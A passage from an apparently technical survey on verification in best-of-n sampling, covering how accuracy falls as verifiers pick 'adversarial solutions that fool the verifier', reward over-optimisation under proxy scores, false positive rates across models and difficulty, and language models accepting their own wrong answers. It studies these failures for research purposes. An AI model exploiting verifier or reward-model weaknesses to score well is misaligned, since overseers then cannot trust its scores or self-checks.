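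Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Random sampling produced these solutions without anyone designing them, and the selection rule picked them for their high scores. Another of their experiments suggests why such solutions exist. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and they inferred that the verifier may rely on fairly coarse heuristics. A heuristic can judge most answers correctly and still give its highest scores to some wrong ones.

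They also let several of the highest-scoring solutions vote on the final answer, instead of using only the top one. With 100 samples, it was best to let the top three to five vote, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30. Those 30 are only about 1% of the samples, so the scores are still useful for narrowing down the candidates even when they can no longer be trusted to pick a single one.

This verifier had the same origin as the generator, but it had learned from answer keys, so the experiment is not strictly self-verification. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model as the verifier. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, generated the answers, and a mathematical reward model called AceMath-7B-RM scored them. On problems from the 2024 AIME, accuracy tended to fall as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000. The AIME has only thirty problems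 a year, so one problem can move the average by three points, which makes the direction of the trend better evidence than its size.

Di and colleagues explain the fall by how people measure a reward model's error. The usual measure is the mean squared error over the generator's answers, which rare answers hardly affect. Suppose a wrong answer turns up on average once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model scores it 1 when it deserves 0. This adds only 0.001 to the mean squared error. With 2,000 samples, however, there is an 86% chance that the answer appears at least once, and it may then well be selected. For any given error, they construct a case in which the expected loss from choosing the top-scoring answer grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of samples until it reaches a constant.

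The proposed remedy, Best-of-Majority, groups the solutions by final answer and discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold. It then submits the remaining answer with the highest average reward. With 2,000 samples and a threshold of 0.5%, an answer must appear at least ten times to be kept. In the AIME experiment, the method's accuracy did not decline significantly as the number of samples grew, and from 200 samples on it was higher than that of both top-score selection and majority voting. On MATH-500 with 500 samples, top-score selection reached 83.6%, majority voting 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold.

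The filter works because it excludes the rare answers on which the reward model is least reliable, but it also excludes rare answers that are correct. In the AIME problem at the start, only one of Gemini's 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, so any threshold above 0.5% would have discarded that answer. The theoretical guarantee for Best-of-Majority requires a threshold equal to three quarters of the model's probability of giving the correct answer, which a user does not know in advance.

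### Selecting unfinished solutions

The harm can also occur before any answer is complete. In step-by-step beam search, a model writes several versions of the next step of a solution, a verifier scores the partial solutions, and the system continues only with those that score highest. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this procedure with plain repeated sampling in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They used two generators, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and again trained the verifiers from the generators' weights. One kind of verifier estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in a correct answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct.

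With a single finished solution, search was far ahead of repeated sampling. On GSM8K, it led by more than 20 points with the verifier that judged steps, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions. At 32 solutions, search was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH. These results show that a verifier can remove correct solutions that a later selector would need. However, they measure coverage, so they do not show that accuracy falls for one submitted answer.

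Another test by Yu and colleagues is closer to top-score selection. They had the verifier keep eight partial solutions at a time and increased the number of candidates it chose from. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it fell. They then examined the failed searches that used the verifier trained to estimate the chance of success. In 77 to 89% of these, the model had at some point written a partial solution that could lead to the correct answer, but the verifier had dropped all such candidates. To decide whether a partial solution could succeed, they completed it 4 or 16 times and checked whether any attempt reached the right answer. A flawed partial solution could pass this check by luck, so the figures may somewhat overstate how many of the failures were due to the verifier.

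The gap was largest on hard problems. With the same verifier and 32 solutions, search trailed repeated sampling by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. Search is most attractive when correct solutions are rare, but that is also when the verifier has the most wrong candidates to rank.

### A strong scorer that chose badly

A verifier that selects well on one benchmark can select badly on another. Iyengar tested an aggregated score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86 to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 samples, while accept/reject selection with language-model judges reached about 81% accuracy. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, while accept/reject selection with a single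 call to one judge reached 46 to 49%.

All of these verifiers were external to the generator. The comparison also changes both the source of the judgment and the selection rule, so it does not prove that higher Weaver scores on GPQA were associated with lower accuracy. It does show that selecting by a more elaborate score is not always better than selecting by a crude verdict.

### Evidence from models that score their own answers

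Dorner and colleagues include a case of strict self-verification, in which Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, answered one GSM8K question 1,000 times and scored its own answers from 0 to 10 after writing out its reasoning. The resulting ROC curve was partly non-concave, so the theorem does not rule out a decline in accuracy for this model on that question. Dorner and colleagues note the non-concavity but do not describe a fall in accuracy.

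Their formula predicted the simulated accuracy to within one percentage point, but they used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the ROC curve and to simulate the selection. The agreement therefore confirms the algebra but would not reveal an error in the estimated curve. The start of the curve, which determines accuracy at large N, is also estimated from the fewest answers. If 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, for example, the part of the curve up to a false positive rate of 1% depends on three wrong answers.

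A broader study of self-verification, *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), found that extra candidates do not consistently narrow the gap between the accuracy of the final answer and pass@N. In its experiments, additional compute reduced the variance, while the bias fell at first and then approached a plateau. One would expect this if repeated judgments average out random errors but not a model's consistent preference for certain wrong answers.

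### The link to reward over-optimisation

Falling accuracy under top-score selection is a special case of over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which increasing a proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They then took the response that a proxy scored highest out of n and scored it with the gold model.

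The gold score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy and d measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of responses. For best-of-n, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n, with a natural logarithm. The score peaks at d = α/2β. Because d grows very slowly with n, the decline takes many samples to appear, and going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples increases d by only 30%. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still held.

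They also asked whether noise alone could explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selection partly favors samples with high noise, but the expected gold score still rises with the proxy score. Since the measured curves turned down, either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise contributed to the fall.

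When an answer is simply right or wrong, the ROC curve gives that condition exactly. Normally distributed noise that affects correct and wrong answers equally produces a concave curve, so accuracy cannot fall. If the noise occasionally produces enormous errors, again regardless of correctness, the highest scores are almost entirely noise, and accuracy rises before falling back to p. Accuracy ends up below p only if the verifier gives its highest scores to wrong answers disproportionately often. As n grows, accuracy settles at the share of correct answers among the highest-scoring ones, whereas the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted has no lower bound.

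## How false acceptances vary across questions and models

The formulas for accept/reject and top-score selection describe a single question, but a published curve averages over a whole benchmark. A model may solve some questions nine times out of ten and others once in a thousand tries. So even if the verifier accepts the same share of wrong answers on every question, the answers it accepts after many attempts are less reliable than those it accepts on the first attempt, because they come from harder questions.

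### Easy questions drop out first

Stroebl and colleagues describe the effect with a mathematical model of easy and hard tasks. They took its values from the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the 164 programming tasks introduced with Codex. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the language model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, on both kinds of task. If the system samples until the verifier accepts a program, these values give the following results.

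| Attempt | Tasks still open | Hard tasks among them | Wrong share among answers accepted on this attempt | Accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 16.5% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 83% | 42.0% | 64.4% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 97% | 58.2% | 67.2% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 99.5% | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 99.9% | 62.5% | 69.8% |
| no limit | 0% | – | 62.6% | 71.6% |

An accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one, whichever attempt produced it. The share of accepted programs that are wrong rises over later attempts only because the easy tasks drop out and the hard ones remain.

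The mixture also makes benchmark averages misleading. In this example, the average single-sample accuracy is 55.9% and the false positive rate is 25%. The ceiling formula gives 83.5% for these values, but the true average ceiling is 71.6%. If the verifier has the same false positive and false negative rates on every question and accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, using the average accuracy always overestimates the ceiling, because the ceiling is then a concave function of p.

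### The wrong share after N attempts

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, study training in which a model samples up to N solutions to a problem and then learns to prefer an accepted solution to a rejected one. A larger N brings in problems on which the verifier accepts nothing until late in the sampling, so they derive how unreliable these late acceptances can be.

They assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer and the same share ε of wrong answers on every question. If the model answers a question correctly with probability α, the verifier accepts an answer with probability

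ρ = α + (1 − α)ε.

Suppose the first acceptance comes on attempt N. The observed pass rate is then 1/N, and setting ρ to this value gives α = (1/N − ε)/(1 − ε). The wrong share among accepted answers is (1 − α)ε/ρ, which becomes

wrong share = ε(N − 1)/(1 − ε), as long as 1/N ≥ ε.

If a model accepts 1% of wrong answers (ε = 1%) and one in N samples passes, 15% of the accepted answers would be wrong at N = 16 and 64% at N = 64. At N = 100, all of them would be wrong, because false acceptances alone would account for the whole observed pass rate of 1%.

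The formula treats the observed pass rate as the true one, but a question with one acceptance in 64 attempts may be easier than that rate suggests if the model was unlucky. Rao and colleagues therefore also average over the possible values of α, assuming all are equally likely. Their integral simplifies to Nε/(1 + Nε), which at ε = 1% gives 14% for N = 16 and 39% for N = 64. The wrong share still rises with N, but the estimate for N = 64 depends heavily on the assumed mix of questions. If the benchmark contains many questions that the model almost never solves, as MATH did for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the true share will be higher than this estimate.

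Rao and colleagues also tested the trend on real solutions. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, without knowing which group a solution came from. They found 28% wrong when the first two attempts had produced one acceptance and one rejection, 35% when the first acceptance came on the third or fourth attempt, and 49% when it came on the fifth to eighth. With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the rise to 49% probably isn't. Two language models that judged larger samples ranked the groups in the same order but found a smaller share of solutions wrong, at most 24% in any group.

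The accepted solutions already had matching final answers, so most of these errors presumably lay in the reasoning. A benchmark that scores only final answers would count such solutions as correct, so the percentages do not carry over to best-of-n accuracy. Some reference answers were also flawed. One problem asked for two values, but its reference solution gave only one.

The size of the increase fits the averaged formula better. With ε chosen so that each formula gives 28% at N = 2, the simple formula predicts 56 to 84% for the middle group and 100% for the last, while the averaged formula predicts 37 to 44% and 49 to 61%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the groups do not correspond exactly to single values of N, but it suggests the simple formula overestimates how fast reliability falls.

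### Weak and strong models with unlimited attempts

Stroebl and colleagues measured how often false acceptances occur on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming tasks, using the original unit tests as the verifier. They judged correctness with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to the same tasks. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones is a false acceptance. They excluded tasks on which a program could pass the extended tests but fail the original ones, so this verifier never rejects a correct program.

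The falsely accepted programs examined had ordinary bugs. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a program from CodeGen-6B also converted each number to an integer, which would turn 2.5 into 2. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. Other programs failed on an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one.

The comparison covered models from several families, including CodeGen, Vicuna, Code Llama, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. Each wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. From these samples, Stroebl and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy ceiling, which is the accuracy it could reach with an infinite sampling budget. They calculated the share of accepted programs that were correct on each task and averaged it over the tasks. This share is unknown for a task on which no program passed. For Command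 Light, a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks had no passing program even after 1,000 attempts each, so they also calculated an upper bound that counted such tasks as all correct and a lower bound that counted them as all wrong.

The ceiling rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy. For many of the weaker models, it was below the accuracy of a single GPT-4o sample, so they could not match it with any number of attempts. Much of the difference came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the link between capability and reliability was stronger on those tasks.

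### When a wrong submission has a cost

The reward curves discussed earlier, which turn down only if wrong submissions are penalized, come from a second experiment. For each HumanEval task, Stroebl and colleagues took 200 programs from a model and submitted the first one that passed the original tests within K attempts. The penalty for a wrong submission was 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the reward for a correct one. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the same programs. When the penalty was 4 times the reward, five attempts or fewer were best for both model families compared, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to submit nothing.

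The two-kind model shows why the reward starts to fall after a few attempts. If the penalty for a wrong submission is c, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if its chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, the limit is 50%. An answer accepted on the second attempt has a 42% chance of being wrong, but on the third attempt the chance is 58%, so K should be 2. With a penalty of 4, the limit is 20%, and only the first attempt is worthwhile. With a penalty of 10, even the first attempt loses on average.

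The downturn comes sooner for some models than others. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose sharply with the number of attempts, K, for Llama 3.1 70B. It rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, which could therefore make many more attempts when the penalty for a wrong answer was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. One possible explanation is that a model solves its easy tasks almost at once if its tasks divide sharply into easy and hard, but solves them gradually if their difficulty is more evenly spread.

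These models date from 2024 or earlier, several were weak even then, and the verifier was a set of tests written by people. The ceilings and the best values of K therefore do not apply directly to a current model that judges its own work. Stroebl and colleagues note that tests written by a model could also reject correct programs. They did not check whether the models had seen the benchmarks in training, and prior exposure could have made the original tests easier to pass.

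### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Stroebl and colleagues conclude that weaker models produce more false positives. Iyengar reused their programs and test results and found that the false positive rate rises with capability. On HumanEval, the rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, and 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between accuracy and false positive rate was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, although the two trends are opposite.

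They are trends in different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the wrong share among accepted answers, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that the tests accept. With a true positive rate of 0.9, both findings can hold at once:

| Generator | Single-sample accuracy | False positive rate | Correct answers accepted, per 100 samples | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 samples | Wrong share among accepted |
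|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.2 | 0.3 | 18 | 24 | 57% |
| Stronger | 0.6 | 0.4 | 54 | 16 | 23% |

The stronger model's wrong answers are more likely to pass the verifier, but it produces half as many of them and three times as many correct answers. No false positive rate for the stronger model could reverse the result in this example. Even if the verifier accepted every wrong answer from that model, wrong answers would make up 40 of the 94 accepted, or 43%.

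The original HumanEval tests accept 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's incorrect programs and 31% of GPT-4o's. Because the tests reject almost no correct programs, passing them multiplies the odds that a program is correct by about 67 for Vicuna-7B and by about 3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are therefore more reliable only if its odds before testing are more than about 21 times as high, as they would be if Vicuna-7B solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o solved more than 70%. This estimate is rough because it applies average rates to tasks of very different difficulty.

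Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models have low ceilings because they understand the tasks less well and tend to write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. By Iyengar's rates, however, a wrong program from a weaker model was less likely to pass than one from a stronger model. The weaker models' accepted programs can be less reliable just because those models write many more wrong programs.

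### Adjusting the threshold to the generator

For a verifier that gives scores, part of the rise in the false positive rate depends on where the threshold is set. Iyengar compared two generators, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using 19 reward models on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers than of the 8B model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what one would expect by chance.

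This means the reward models gave higher scores to the stronger generator's answers, both correct and wrong, so a fixed threshold accepted more of both. Recalibration removed the effect. The test counts only the direction of each difference, so it does not show that the false positive rates became equal. It also covers only two generators from one family, so it does not show that the same would happen with other models. Recalibration is not possible with a set of unit tests that a program either passes or fails, because there is no threshold to adjust.

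A verifier's false positive rate depends on where the wrong answers come from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, gives two extreme cases. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions that researchers had made by corrupting correct ones, though it also rejected 39.2% of correct solutions. Yet the same model's top-scoring answers on AIME problems tended to become less accurate as Di and colleagues drew more samples. A low false positive rate on artificial errors therefore does not guarantee good selection when the errors are a model's own. At the other extreme, researchers gave language-model judges answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted an average of 80.6% of them, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

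### Stronger generators on the same questions

Iyengar's comparison of programs leaves open another explanation for the rise. A strong model fails on fewer tasks, and these may be the ones with the weakest tests, so its errors could pass more often without being any subtler. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared generators on the same questions, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in natural language. GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each judged answers from all fifteen models. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect. To measure how well verifiers caught errors, Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that every generator had answered incorrectly at least once, and counted one wrong answer per generator on each question.

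Errors from stronger generators were harder to catch for nearly every verifier and in all three subjects. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. At a false positive rate of 83%, acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1.2, even if the verifier accepts every correct answer, so filtering adds very little. The true positive rate changed much less, staying mostly above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest generators.

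An example from Zhou and colleagues suggests why. Two people each choose a number at random from the first six primes, and the probability that the sum is even is 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then contradicted itself by adding all of them together and answering 1. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people choose 2, but its reasoning was otherwise consistent and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B followed this reasoning and accepted it, although it had solved the problem correctly when checking the weaker model's answer.

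Because of this difference in detectability, verification can help a weaker generator more than a stronger one. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o as the verifier and measured what share of the answers it accepted were correct. On mathematics problems that the models solved 70 to 80% of the time on average, verification narrowed Gemma2-9B's gap with the stronger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The gain was largest for weak to medium generators, whose errors GPT-4o could catch and whose correct answers it usually accepted.

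A weaker generator can overtake a stronger one in this way. With τ = 0.9, a generator with p = 0.4 and f = 0.1 has a ceiling of 86%, while one with p = 0.6 and f = 0.4 has a ceiling of 77%. This is compatible with the infinite-budget result of Stroebl and colleagues, who compared a single sample from GPT-4o with repeated samples from weaker models. The generator with p = 0.2 and f = 0.3 in the earlier table has a ceiling of 43%, which is below the 60% accuracy of a single sample from the stronger generator.

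### Harder questions

Zhou and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by its average solve rate across all fifteen models. In every subject and model family, verifiers accepted a smaller share of correct answers as questions became harder. The share of wrong answers they accepted showed no clear trend with difficulty.

A likely reason is that verifiers often solve the question themselves and compare answers. In one example, two people have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. One moves a random ball into the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in the second bag are the colour of the ball that was first moved. The small model Qwen2.5-3B answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, the verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

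Harder questions lower the ceiling because the model produces fewer correct answers and the verifier rejects a larger share of them. In the two-kind model, if the true positive rate on hard tasks were 70% instead of 100%, the ceiling on those tasks would drop from 37% to 29%. The late-acceptance formula assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer, but its result hardly depends on this because the formula starts from the observed pass rate. If the verifier rejects some correct answers, the same pass rate implies that the model produces more of them. With a true positive rate of 50%, the wrong share at ε = 1% and N = 16 is 14% instead of 15%.

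When a question has only a few possible answers, a verifier that solves it and compares answers can do worse than chance. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always chooses the same wrong one. It rejects every correct answer and accepts every wrong answer that matches its own, which is half of all wrong answers if the generator picks both wrong options equally often. The ceiling on best-of-n accuracy for that question is zero. Zhou and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected was below 50% on hard natural-language reasoning questions.

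A stronger verifier helped most on questions of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the same average stayed around 65% for all but the weakest verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* reports a wider spread, with general-purpose language models losing about 20 points of verification accuracy on hard items and the best systems losing 8. Readers cannot tell from a single accuracy figure whether the loss comes from rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones, which matters for the ceiling on best-of-n accuracy.

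The evidence on how the false positive rate changes with difficulty is less consistent. Zhou and colleagues separately tested two verifiers that reason at length, the thinking versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Both caught more errors on easier questions, so their false positive rates were highest on hard ones. On GPQA, however, Iyengar found that difficulty correlated with both the share of correct answers that language-model judges accepted (0.54) and the share of wrong answers they accepted (0.65). Iyengar does not say whether higher difficulty scores mean harder questions, but describes a language model that checks bug fixes as more lenient on easy issues. If GPQA follows the same pattern, judges accept larger shares of both correct and wrong answers on easy questions, and the lower false positive rate on hard questions partly offsets the loss of correct answers.

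Whichever way the rates vary, using a single pair for the whole benchmark hides the pattern and distorts forecasts. Iyengar used pooled rates to predict how much accuracy on GPQA would improve if a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges replaced a single call. For 64 candidate answers, the predicted gain was 10.0 points and the actual gain was 4.8. Using each calibration question's own answers and acceptance rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, allowing the verifier's error rates to vary between issues halved the average forecast error, from 5.4 points to 2.7.

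## What changes when a model verifies its own answers

The common worry about self-verification is that the reasoning that led a model to a wrong answer will also lead it to accept that answer when checking. The hypothesis is that a model's false positive rate is higher on its own wrong answers than on equally subtle wrong answers from a dissimilar model.

The words "equally subtle" matter because some generators' errors are harder for every verifier to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose models A and B each accept 60% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's. Then A accepts more of its own errors only because they are harder to spot, and neither model favours itself. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed errors most often in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also missed them most often in Gemini's.

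### Own errors and other models' errors

Separating the two effects requires having several models judge each other's wrong answers. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small open-weight models that read both images and text. The models answered questions about medical images, and then each model judged all 20,394 wrong answers from the six without being told which model had written them. After a regression adjusted for how lenient each verifier was in general and how easily each generator's errors passed, all six models still had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer when it was their own, by a factor of between 2.3 and 8.5. At those factors, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

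A smaller experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, tested whether the models favoured everything they had written. On average, they accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers. The difference between these two gaps was 7 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 12, and ranged from −7 to +26 across models.

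A model that favors its own answers during verification would lower the accuracy ceiling of accept/reject selection, even if it favored correct and wrong answers equally. For example, if a generator is right 20% of the time and its verifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.3, the ceiling is 40%. Raising both rates by 10.5 points brings their ratio closer to 1 and lowers the ceiling to 36%. If the true positive rate rises by 10.5 points but the false positive rate rises by 17.6, the ceiling falls to 32%.

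These effect sizes may not carry over to mathematics or programming. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. In a side comparison of five models, the false acceptance rate was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical images than on general ones.

### Shared gaps and familiar reasoning

A model might accept its own errors as correct for at least three reasons. It may lack the knowledge to see the mistake, it may favour reasoning that resembles its own, or, while solving the problem, it may already have removed the errors it can detect, leaving the ones it can't.

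Jin and colleagues tested for gaps in knowledge by asking the models to answer again without seeing their earlier answer. Of 1,503 questions they had got wrong, the models got 8% right the second time and gave the same wrong answer, or one compatible with it, to 76%. Since the earlier answer could not have swayed them, even a check with no bias towards that answer would have missed most of these errors.

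A different model used as the verifier can have the same gaps as the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also between models that were individually accurate. The errors of a strong verifier from another company are therefore not fully independent of those of a strong generator.

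The evidence that models prefer familiar reasoning is weaker than it first looks. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models compare their own answers with another model's. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong and the other was right. But a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated this study and three similar ones with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. About half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On a reading comprehension test, Llama-3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers less than it favoured other models' wrong answers. But on a test of general helpfulness,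 Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own by 23 points.

A model is more likely to accept a wrong answer that is plausible, even one it did not write. In an experiment from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model accepted 31% of the wrong answers chosen to be hard to reject, 11% of the easy ones and 2% of unrelated ones. The signal-detection statistics for its own errors imply that it accepts about 60% of them. The higher rate could reflect a preference for its own work, but a model's own errors are also, almost by definition, plausible to it.

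In best-of-n sampling, every candidate comes from the same model. If the model's preference for its own answers raises every score equally, the top-scoring answer stays the same. When answers are accepted or rejected individually, the preference has the same effect as lowering the acceptance threshold. It can change which answer ranks first only if it favors some candidates over others, such as the model's most typical solution.

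### Self-, same-family and cross-family verification

Lu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 37 open-weight models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Six covered school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), commonsense questions, graduate-level science (GPQA), and two parts of MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. The other three were synthetic: Sudoku, 4 × 4 matrix multiplication and small logic problems (3SAT). Each verifier judged answers from itself, its own family or other families.

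They compared these settings by verifier gain (precision minus single-sample accuracy), which in the notation used earlier equals

gain = p(1 − p)(τ − f) / s,

where s is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The resampling test described earlier supports using this measure to compare pairs, although none of the twelve models in it had more than 14 billion parameters.

Self-verification gave the smallest gains, same-family verification somewhat larger ones and cross-family verification the largest. Contrary to earlier work on older models, more accurate models did not gain more from verifying themselves. They had higher false positive rates on their own answers and on those of their family, but slightly lower rates on other families' answers.

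Training for reasoning widened the contrast between self-verification and verification for other model families. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with their base versions, which had not had this training. The training raised average accuracy by 8.2 points for Qwen2.5 and 35.4 points for Qwen3. When the trained models verified their own answers, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and the gain from verification fell. They improved as verifiers for other model families.

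Not all of this is evidence of a bias towards a model's own answers. The factor p(1 − p) in the formula makes the gain small for any very accurate generator. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.4, the gain is 19 points if the generator is right half the time and 5 points if it is right 90% of the time. When a strong model verifies itself, the generator is strong, whereas the model's cross-family average includes many weaker generators. The false positive rate does not depend on p in this way, but the errors of strong generators are harder to catch. The regression by Jin and colleagues removes that effect, but Lu and colleagues' averages do not.

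Some pairs counted as cross-family are closely related, which probably makes the measured contrast smaller than it would be between unrelated models. Base and trained versions of the same model count as different families, and the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly, by converting solutions to numerical vectors and comparing the generator's with the verifier's in 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. In both groups, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, but verifier gain fell clearly with similarity only in the cross-family pairs. The false positive rate also rose with a second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text.

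They interpret the pattern as a bias towards familiar reasoning. Shared gaps in knowledge would also produce it, because two models that make the same mistake for the same reason also write similar solutions. The differences between tasks suggest that knowledge plays a part. Gains were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT, where a verifier can test an answer against the conditions of the problem. They were smaller on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

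### Checking during the solution

The remaining explanation is that a model has already checked its work before it submits an answer. This could raise the false positive rate even if the model's judgment stays the same. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and can recognise 24 of its 40 errors. A separate check that accepts every correct answer and the 16 errors the model can't recognise has a false positive rate of 40% and a verifier gain of 19 points. Now suppose the model finds and fixes 20 of the recognisable errors while solving. It gets 80 questions right, but it can't recognise 16 of the 20 remaining errors. The false positive rate rises to 80%, and the gain falls to 3 points.

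Lu and colleagues attribute Qwen3 and DeepSeek's small gains from self-verification to the models already checking their work as they solve a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's. For Llama3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more, the figure was 1 to 2%.

The correlation is consistent with the explanation but is weak evidence for it. It rests on four model families, and the two that check themselves are also more accurate and were trained differently, either of which could reduce the gain. The search also counts a solution as self-checking if it contains "wait" once, even if the model then repeats the same error.

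Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what such checks achieve. They located every candidate answer that eight reasoning models reached while solving mathematics problems, and compared the first with the last. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, were also in Lu and colleagues' study. Over 90% of the passages after the first candidate confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Together, these later passages raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

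In the example above, an improvement of 3.5 points instead of 20 would reduce the verifier gain from 19 points to 16. Checks after the first answer therefore seem to help too little to explain a gain near zero. Kang and colleagues did not count corrections that a model makes before its first answer, which could have a larger effect.

A separate verification call may also catch errors that the model missed while writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own output or in a user's message. Most models corrected the error far more often when it was in the user's message, and this "blind spot" averaged 64.5% by the benchmark's measure. So even a model that checks itself while solving may benefit from a separate check. A more direct test of Lu and colleagues' explanation would be to switch off a model's long reasoning while it solves, keep the verifier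 the same, and see whether the gain returns.

### Best-of-16 on programming problems

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026; not the lead author of *Variation in Verification*) tested self-verification directly in best-of-n sampling. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, 1,920 in total. The model then judged each program without seeing the unit tests, and the system used accept/reject selection.

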